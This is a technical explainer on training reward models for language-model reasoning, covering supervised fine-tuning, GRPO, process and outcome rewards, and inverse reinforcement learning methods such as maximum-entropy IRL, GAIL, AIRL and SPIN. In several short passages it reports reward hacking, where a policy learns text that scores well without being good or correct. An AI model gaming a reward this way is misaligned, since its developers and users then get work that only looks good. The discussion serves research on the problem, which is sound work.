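# Learning reward models for step-by-step reasoning from expert demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

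## How language models are trained to reason, and where the reward comes from

A reward model for reasoning is a learned function that scores a language model's worked solutions so that further training can make high-scoring ones more likely. Most reward models learn from the judgments of people or programs, which label answers or single steps as right or wrong, or pick the better of two solutions. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 instead aim to infer the scoring function from worked solutions written by experts, without any such judgments.

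### Generating text as a chain of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one and appends it to the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this as a Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning. At time $t$, the state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_t$. The transition is deterministic because the new state is always the old one with the chosen token appended, so the only randomness is in sampling the token.

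The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token; $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A trace is the full text for one problem, including the reasoning steps and the final answer. Suppose the prompt is "Pens come in boxes of 6. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pens. How many does she keep?" One trace runs "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15." Another runs "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 13. Answer: 13." The traces first differ at a single token, where the second has 13 instead of 15, and its final answer repeats the error.

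A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number attached to a token in its context, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trace. (Textbook definitions often shrink later rewards by a discount factor; Pan and colleagues leave it out.) Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the maximum length. An outcome reward is zero on every token except the last, where it depends only on the final answer: 1 for the trace that ends in 15, 0 for the one that ends in 13. A process reward puts scores on individual tokens or steps, so it can approve "4 × 6 = 24" in both traces and object only to "24 − 9 = 13".

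Every distinct string is a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token sequences. A learned reward must therefore score text that was not in its training data, and Pan and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as training moves the policy further from its starting point.

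### Imitating the expert

The simplest use of an expert demonstration, meaning a trace or an answer from a person or a stronger model, is to copy it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the policy to give high probability to the demonstration's tokens:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y^E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^E_t \mid x, y^E_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $y^E$ is the expert's trace and $T$ is its length. At each position, the model receives the expert's text so far, and the update raises the probability of the expert's next token. For example, after "24 − 9 =", the update raises the probability of "15".

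SFT trains the policy only on states that the expert visited, but in use the policy has to continue from states it generated itself. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe this as a mismatch between training and inference. If the policy generates "24 − 9 = 13", it reaches a state that appears in no demonstration, because the expert did not make that mistake, and the SFT objective does not train the policy to notice and correct it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that SFT provides no way to compare possible next steps.

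Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can still compete with reinforcement learning in practice. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on human solutions to grade-school word problems and took the most common answer among 96 samples. It got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers began training its successor on a few thousand demonstrations.

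### Reinforcing the model's own traces

Reinforcement learning moves the training onto text that the policy generates itself. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the update to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make token $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. $\Psi_t$ measures how good the token was, so the update makes the token more likely when $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $\Psi_t$, which is usually an advantage, meaning how much better the token was than average.

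Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the methods in this field use, takes its average from a group of attempts at the same question. The algorithm samples $G$ traces from the current policy, scores each one, and standardises the scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With outcome rewards, every token of trace $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process rewards, standardising all the step rewards in the group together and setting each token's advantage to the sum of the standardised rewards from its own step to the end. The table shows both calculations for four attempts at the pen problem, where a step earns 1 if it and all the steps before it are sound.

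| Trace | Outcome reward | Advantage, all tokens | Step rewards | Advantage, first step | Advantage, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2.58 | +1.29 |
| B: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 13 | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | +0.52 | −0.77 |
| C: 4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 9 = 15 | 1 | +1 | 0, 0 | −1.55 | −0.77 |
| D: 4 + 6 = 10; 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1.55 | −0.77 |

The outcome rewards have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives the advantages of plus and minus one. The update raises the probability of every token in A and lowers that of every token in D, as it should. But it also lowers the probability of "4 × 6 = 24" in trace B, which is correct, and raises that of "4 × 6 = 26" in trace C, where two errors happen to cancel. Over many groups, the correct step will tend to be reinforced more, since it leads to 15 more often than the incorrect one does, but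 the signal about any one step is noisy. Step rewards (mean 0.375, standard deviation 0.48) fix both problems by giving B's first step a small positive advantage and every step in C a negative one.

Standardising gives a rare success a larger advantage. If only one of the four traces had reached 15, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others' would have been −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, so some later versions of the algorithm, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard such groups.

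The full objective has two brakes. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that a single update gains nothing by moving it far from 1:

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and the objective averages the whole expression over tokens and traces. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, so the penalty is optional.

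*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero with 16 traces per question and a programmed check of the answers raised its pass@1 (the share of problems a single sampled trace answers correctly) from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. It is less clear what such training adds. In the earlier and much smaller experiments of *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. This suggests that training mostly increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce.

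### Four sources of reward

GRPO works the same way wherever the reward $r_i$ comes from, so it is easy to swap one reward for another. The result of training depends almost entirely on the choice of reward.

When answers can be checked, developers use a verifier, which is a program or model outside the training loop that judges whether an answer is correct. For R1-Zero, a program compared the final answer, given in a prescribed format, with the known answer, or ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models in this part of the training because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being good, and that retraining them to keep up took a lot of computation.

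A verifier needs a known answer or a test suite, and it passes trace C. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct final answers come with faulty reasoning. They had people check the reasoning and counted a trace error wherever at least one step was wrong. They mainly contrast the best model reinforced directly on final answers, with a trace error of 12.4%, and the best method with step-level feedback, at 3.8%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of step labels, because the model at 12.4% had seen only five worked examples. When the same answer-only reinforcement started from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions, with the same way of choosing among samples, trace error was 3.7%. The ratings are also rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree that there is an error and 22.8% if one is enough. Still, the human solutions seem to account for much of the improvement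 that Uesato and colleagues credit to feedback on steps.

The direct remedy is to have people label each step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution. After discarding about a fifth of the data, partly because annotators disagreed, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They tested their reward models by reranking, which means sampling many traces for a problem and returning the one with the highest score. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the reward model trained on step labels selected a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for a majority vote.

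The two models in that comparison had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on identical data, changing only the kind of label. Their large reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. The model trained on step labels again performed better. However, Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train a policy, and Uesato and colleagues had found that the kind of label made little difference to final-answer accuracy on easier problems.

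Step labels are expensive to produce. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls them the gold standard for assigning credit, but says they require an expert to evaluate every step of every trace, or a formal verifier to check each inference. A model trained to predict these labels is again a learned scorer, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that using one to score steps brings back the gaming and opacity that programmed checks had removed from scoring answers.

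Step labels need not come from people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it by brute repetition. From the end of the step, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times, reaching answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The soft label is the fraction that match the known answer $a^*$,

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*),$$

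and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Suppose that three of four completions from "4 × 6 = 24" arrive at 15: the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label 1. If one of four completions from "4 × 6 = 26" blunders its way to 15, that step gets 0.25 and, again, 1.

This is the method's characteristic error, and it becomes more common with more completions, because more attempts produce more lucky successes. Against 160 hand-labelled steps, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. The labels were still good enough to train on. Reinforcement learning with the resulting process reward raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% using an outcome reward model. The approach needs considerable computation to turn a known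 final answer, $a^*$, into step labels, and it cannot be used where no such answer exists.

Preference labels do without a correct answer. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y^w$ over $y^l$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores by assuming that

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x, y^w) - R(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

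A response that scores two points above its rival should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every response for a prompt changes nothing. The choices are normally between whole responses, so *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preference learning as an extension of outcome supervision.

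Preference pairs can be slow and expensive to collect from people, but a model can also do the judging. DeepSeek-AI built 66,000 pairs for general helpfulness from the judgments of one of its own models. It then used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. When the reward reflects which response a judge liked, a policy can learn to write more likeable responses that are no more correct, and a long derivation leaves more room for this than a short reply.

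That leaves out much intellectual work. Cai and colleagues give the examples of analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis. Acceptable answers in these areas vary too much for a program to check, but examples of good answers are plentiful, such as highly upvoted replies on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. SFT can train a policy to imitate those answers, but it provides no score for the text the policy generates on its own. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to derive that score from the expert solutions by inferring a reward under which the experts' behaviour is near-optimal.

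## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning for an expert who acts optimally, given either the expert's full policy or a finite set of observed trajectories. Many rewards fit such an expert. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore used linear programming to find, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from worse ones.

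### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform about as well as the expert without ever identifying the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. Their example was driving, with features for collisions and for the choice of lane. For the pen problem, the features might be the number of false equations and the number of steps. The expected return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1,

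$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The bound holds whatever the weights are, so the learner does not need to know them.

In each round, the algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains a policy to be optimal under those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds needed in theory grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The result is one of the collected policies or a random mixture of them.

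More than one policy can match the expert's averages. If the expert's traces average two steps, a policy that always writes two steps matches, and so does one that alternates between one step and three.

### The maximum-entropy model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes that choice using a principle from statistics. Of the distributions over traces that reproduce the expert's feature averages, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. Any other choice would add a preference that the data do not support.

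The form of this distribution follows from a short calculation. Let $f(y)$ be the feature totals of trace $y$ and $\bar f$ the expert's average. The problem is to maximize $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ subject to $\sum_y p(y) f(y) = \bar f$ and $\sum_y p(y) = 1$. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint ($\theta$ and $\lambda$) and setting the derivative with respect to $p(y)$ to zero gives

$$-\log p(y) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(y) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(y) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f(y)}.$$

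The multipliers $\theta$ play the part of the reward weights. Later methods replace the weighted sum with any learned function $R_\phi(x, y)$ of the prompt and the trace, usually a neural network with parameters $\phi$:

$$p_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(x,y)}}{Z_\phi(x)}, \qquad Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{R_\phi(x,y')}.$$

Under this model, two traces with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trace that scores two points more than another is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. This allows the expert to make occasional mistakes, which a strict assumption of optimality would forbid. Ziebart and colleagues needed an approximation for settings where actions have random outcomes, but text generation does not need one because appending a given token always has the same result.

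Fitting the reward means making the demonstrations as probable as possible, that is, maximizing

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[R_\phi(x,y)\big] - \log Z_\phi(x).$$

The derivative of the second term is itself an average:

$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)} \sum_{y'} e^{R_\phi(x,y')}\, \nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y') = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y')\big],$$

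so the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

Each update raises the reward of the expert's traces and lowers the reward of traces that are probable under the current reward. If $p_\phi$ gives too much probability to "24 − 9 = 13", the updates lower that trace's reward until the excess disappears. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\nabla_\phi R_\phi$ is the feature vector, and the gradient is zero exactly when the average features of the expert's traces match the average under $p_\phi$, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition.

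The distribution $p_\phi$ is also the best policy for the current reward, provided that the policy earns a bonus for its entropy $H(\pi)$. Substituting $R_\phi = \log p_\phi + \log Z_\phi$ shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\phi] + H(\pi) = \log Z_\phi - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\phi).$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi = p_\phi$ and positive otherwise, so $p_\phi$ is the best policy for the current reward. The second average in the gradient is over this policy's traces, and computing it exactly requires solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward.

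### Why the sum is out of reach for text

Ziebart and colleagues could carry out the calculation for taxi routes. They fitted the model to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so they could not all be listed. But many routes pass through the same segment. The algorithm works backwards from the destination, computes the total weight of all continuations from each segment once, and reuses it for every route that reaches that segment. They still sped up the fitting by considering only reasonably good routes. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

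The shortcut fails for language because every distinct text is its own state, so the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin, with no shared continuations to reuse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the normalising sum $Z_\phi(x)$ has $10^{2500}$ terms for traces of 500 tokens alone, and it changes with the prompt and $\phi$.

Computing the gradient requires only an average under $p_\phi$, which can be estimated from samples. But drawing those samples requires a policy already trained to match $p_\phi$, and $p_\phi$ changes whenever the reward does. One solution is to sample from a policy that lags behind $p_\phi$ and correct the mismatch with importance weights. Another is to train two models against each other.

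### Training a critic against the policy

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the aim is only to act like the expert, since learning one takes a lot of computation to run reinforcement learning in an inner loop. They proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimizing it produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. A method can therefore train a policy to match those frequencies directly.

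GAIL trains two networks in turn. A critic $D$ receives traces from the expert and from the policy and learns to classify them by source, and the policy then takes a small reinforcement learning step towards whatever the critic classifies as the expert's. (Ho and Ermon have the critic output the probability that the policy was the source; here $D$ is always the probability that it was the expert.) With equal numbers of traces from each source, the critic maximizes

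$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log(1 - D(y))].$$

A trace $y$ contributes $\pi_E(y)\log D(y) + \pi(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to this objective, where $\pi_E(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are its probabilities under the expert and the policy. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives the best possible critic,

$$D^*(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_E(y) + \pi(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

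The critic's log-odds equal the log of the density ratio, which is the trace's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the policy. We can't directly compute the probability that a human expert would produce a given solution, but a classifier can estimate this ratio from samples alone. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the log-odds as a reward for a language model's responses. Since a classifier normally computes its log-odds before converting them to a probability, the reward requires no extra computation.

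The average of this reward over the policy's own traces is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$, which is at most zero and reaches zero only when the policy matches the expert. SFT minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving little probability to anything the expert does, so a small model may spread its probability over every style in the data. Maximizing the average reward instead penalizes text that the expert would rarely write, and a small model can do well by reproducing only some of the expert's styles.

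Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while straightforward imitation never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On one simple task, a reaching arm, imitation needed less data than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert by reinforcement learning, and Ho and Ermon suggested reducing this by starting from a policy trained by imitation. Interaction is easier to obtain with language, because the policy can generate traces without a robot or an annotator.

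The density-ratio result assumes a perfect critic and unlimited data. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of demonstrations omits almost everything the expert might do, so a policy that matched it exactly would never do those things. A large enough critic could memorize the demonstrations and reject every other trace. To be useful, it must treat good traces it hasn't seen like the demonstrations.

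### A worked example

Suppose the pen problem has only three possible traces. The full trace contains both equations and ends in 15, the terse one contains only "24 − 9 = 15", and the wrong one ends in 13. The expert writes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The maximum-entropy reward is $\log \pi_E(y)$ plus an unknown constant, so the table gives each trace's reward relative to that of the full trace.

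| Trace | Expert | Policy | Critic output | Log-odds | Log-odds once the policy equals the expert | Maximum-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | +0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.95 |

For this policy, the log-odds are a sensible training signal because they push it to write the full trace more often and the wrong one less often, with no change to the terse one. However, they differ from the maximum-entropy reward. The terse trace beats the wrong one by 1.61 points in log-odds but by only 0.69 in reward. The difference of 0.92 is $\log(0.5/0.2)$, which reflects how much more often the policy writes the wrong trace than the terse one. Because the maximum-entropy reward measures how often the expert writes a trace, it puts the terse trace closer to the wrong trace than to the full one,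 even though the terse trace is correct.

Once training succeeds, the policy's probabilities match the expert's at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best critic then outputs 0.5 for every trace, so all the log-odds are zero. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), conclude that GAIL's critic is unsuitable as a reward. If it were used to train a new policy, every trace would get the same score. The earlier critic wouldn't work either, because its log-odds were a correction for one particular policy, and a policy that maximized them with no other constraint would write only the full trace.

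AIRL keeps the reward by building the policy's probability into the critic. In the version for whole traces, which Fu and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, the critic has the form

$$D(y) = \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + \pi(y)},$$

where $f$ is the learned part and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the trace, which a language model can compute exactly. Comparing this with $D^*$ shows that the best $f(y)$ is $\log \pi_E(y)$. For the three traces, $f$ is −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, both before and after the policy catches up. The critic's output still falls to 0.5 at the end, since $0.7/(0.7+0.7) = 0.5$, but $f$ keeps the expert's preferences, with the same differences as the last column of the table.

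The policy is still trained on the log-odds, which here equal $f(y) - \log \pi(y)$. The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over traces sampled from the policy is the policy's entropy, so training maximizes the learned reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the maximum-entropy model. A new policy trained on the saved $f$ with the same bonus would converge to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Fu and colleagues found that judging whole trajectories made learning noisy and that it worked very poorly, so they moved the critic to single actions. The best $f(s,a)$ is then the log-probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. This is a valid reward, but in several of their experiments it simply encouraged copying the expert, even after a change to the environment had made the expert's actions wrong. Their remedy was to split $f$ into two learned functions,

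$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The terms in $h$ are potential shaping: they add the change in some function of the state to each step's reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Ideally, $h$ absorbs the expert's expectations about the future and $g$ is left as the reward proper. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the condition for this to work: if the true reward depends only on the state and $g$ is restricted in the same way, $g$ recovers it up to a constant.

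AIRL did about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks, and far better when the environment changed between training and testing. That advantage does not carry over directly to language, because appending a token has the same effect in training and testing. A learned reward for reasoning has to transfer to new problems and to policies that make different mistakes, and the experiments on control tasks did not test either.

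### How this differs from imitation and preference learning

Imitation learning produces a policy, whereas IRL produces a reward that can also be used to train a different model later. GAIL has a critic, but it is still an imitation method because it produces a policy.

Imitation and IRL have more in common than this suggests, because the maximum-entropy method and SFT both maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. If $R_\phi$ can be any function at all, $p_\phi$ can be any distribution, and the two have the same optimum. The difference has to come from restrictions on the reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, illustrate it with one prompt, three possible answers, a reference model that gives each answer a third, and a single demonstration of the last answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. Their version of IRL limits the reward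 to the range from 0 to $R$ and penalizes distance from the reference model with weight $\beta$, which gives the demonstrated answer

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2 + e^{R/\beta}}.$$

With $R/\beta = 2$, the demonstrated answer has probability 0.79, and the other answers keep 0.11 each. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage over SFT because the trained model retains the reference model's knowledge. However, the advantage comes from the limit on the reward, and with $R/\beta = 5$ the demonstrated answer already has probability 0.99.

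Preference learning also contrasts two texts, but they usually come from the same model, and a judge decides which one wins. In IRL, one text comes from the expert and the other from the policy, and the expert's text wins because of its source. A correct solution to the pen problem still counts as the loser if the policy wrote it. Over many samples this does little harm if the expert writes such solutions at least as often as the policy does, since the density ratio then favours them. But because no single comparison includes a judgment of quality, the method has to assume that the expert's text is better on the whole.

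### Expert text against policy text

In 2024, three groups used this contrast to train language models, mostly for general helpfulness and harmlessness and without a focus on reasoning. The simplest method came from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (SPIN). As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, describes the procedure, the model answers every prompt in an SFT dataset, and each human answer is paired with the model's own, the human's as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. Training then uses the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

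$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^E \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^E \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y^E$ is the human answer, $\tilde y$ is the model's, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. After each round, the trained model replaces the frozen copy and generates a new set of losing answers.

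Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with SPIN and found that one round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new preference examples. A second round did better than DPO on most of the test datasets. This suggests that the existing demonstrations contained information that the model had not learned from SFT. SPIN's reward is implicit in the log-ratios inside the loss, and it disappears in the same way as GAIL's. Once the frozen copy matches the human writers, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, and leaving the policy unchanged minimizes the loss.

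Li and colleagues reached a similar algorithm starting from maximum-entropy IRL. They train the reward model to widen the gap $R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde y)$ between expert and policy text, and the policy to narrow it, with a penalty on the policy for moving away from the reference model. One of their two algorithms trains an explicit reward model with the gradient derived above, using samples from the policy to estimate the average. The other leaves the reward implicit and is closely related to SPIN.

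In one test, they trained models only on the preferred responses from a dataset of preference pairs. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, whereas both IRL models favoured the preferred response. The effect on general ability was smaller, with the average score on a public leaderboard rising from 59.47% to 61.03%.

Repeated adversarial training takes a lot of compute and is unstable for large models, so Sun and van der Schaar trained the critic only once. They first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then used samples from the fine-tuned model as positives and the initial model's responses as negatives. They warn that if the expert responses themselves were the positives, the critic could learn to recognise the author from details such as formatting or choice of verbs, and training on its scores would then reward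 those details. Samples from the two closely related models differ mostly in what the fine-tuning changed. However, the reward also misses whatever fine-tuning fails to pick up from the expert.

They tested this with demonstrations from GPT-4, using the small model GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. The critic reranked samples from the fine-tuned model, and separate public reward models scored the selected responses. Among the critics they built from demonstrations, the one trained on the two related models did best. GPT-4 then compared the selected responses with the fine-tuned model's ordinary output and with responses selected by a reward model trained on preference labels.

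| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Preference reward model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful | Preference reward model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

Sun and van der Schaar describe the critic as matching the preference reward model, but by these figures it was better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. The comparison may also overstate the critic's performance, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. The critic rewards resemblance to GPT-4's responses, which GPT-4 might rate highly for reasons unrelated to quality. The scores from the separate reward models are less susceptible to this problem.

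A year later, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) surveyed work of this kind in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They link the growing interest in reinforcement learning for language models partly to the success of reasoning models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to features similar to Abbeel and Ng's. Their small critic receives only a few measurements of each response, which keeps the reward interpretable and gives the critic less information about who wrote the response. They report improvements from reranking and from reinforcement learning, both with and without a prior SFT stage. But as Ho and Ermon had pointed out about the early methods, if a short list of features leaves out what makes the expert's work good, no weighting of those features will reproduce that work. Measuring a whole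 response also produces a single score, which would not show which equation in a derivation is false.

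## What the method assumes and what demonstrations leave undetermined

Scoring each step separately would show which equation is false, and expert traces contain the steps. Learning step scores from these traces requires several assumptions about the expert and the data. Even if all of them hold, the expert's behaviour does not fully determine the reward. In text, it leaves undetermined how credit is divided among the steps.

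### How the expert makes mistakes

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner must assume a rule that connects them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common rules. An optimal expert always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy expert maximizes the return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy. For text, this gives the maximum-entropy model, $\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}$. The temperature $\alpha$ was 1 in the earlier examples.

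Each rule assumes that mistakes are either absent or random. This works for an expert who occasionally writes 13 for 15, because the correct trace is still the most common one, but not for a demonstrator who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and so writes "24 − 9 = 25" every time. The learner would give this trace the highest reward, since nothing in the data marks it as an error.

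The choice between the two noisy rules also matters for text, because the same method can usually be worded in many ways. Suppose method A has ten wordings, each with a reward of 1, and method B has one wording with a reward of 0. A Boltzmann-rational expert (with $\beta = 1$) who chooses the method before the wording compares 1 with 0 and picks A 73% of the time. Each wording of A then appears 7.3% of the time, and B's single wording appears 27% of the time. A learner that assumes the maximum-entropy model infers rewards from the probabilities of whole traces, so it assigns B a reward $\log(0.269/0.073) = 1.30$ points higher than each wording of A, even though the expert prefers A by one point.

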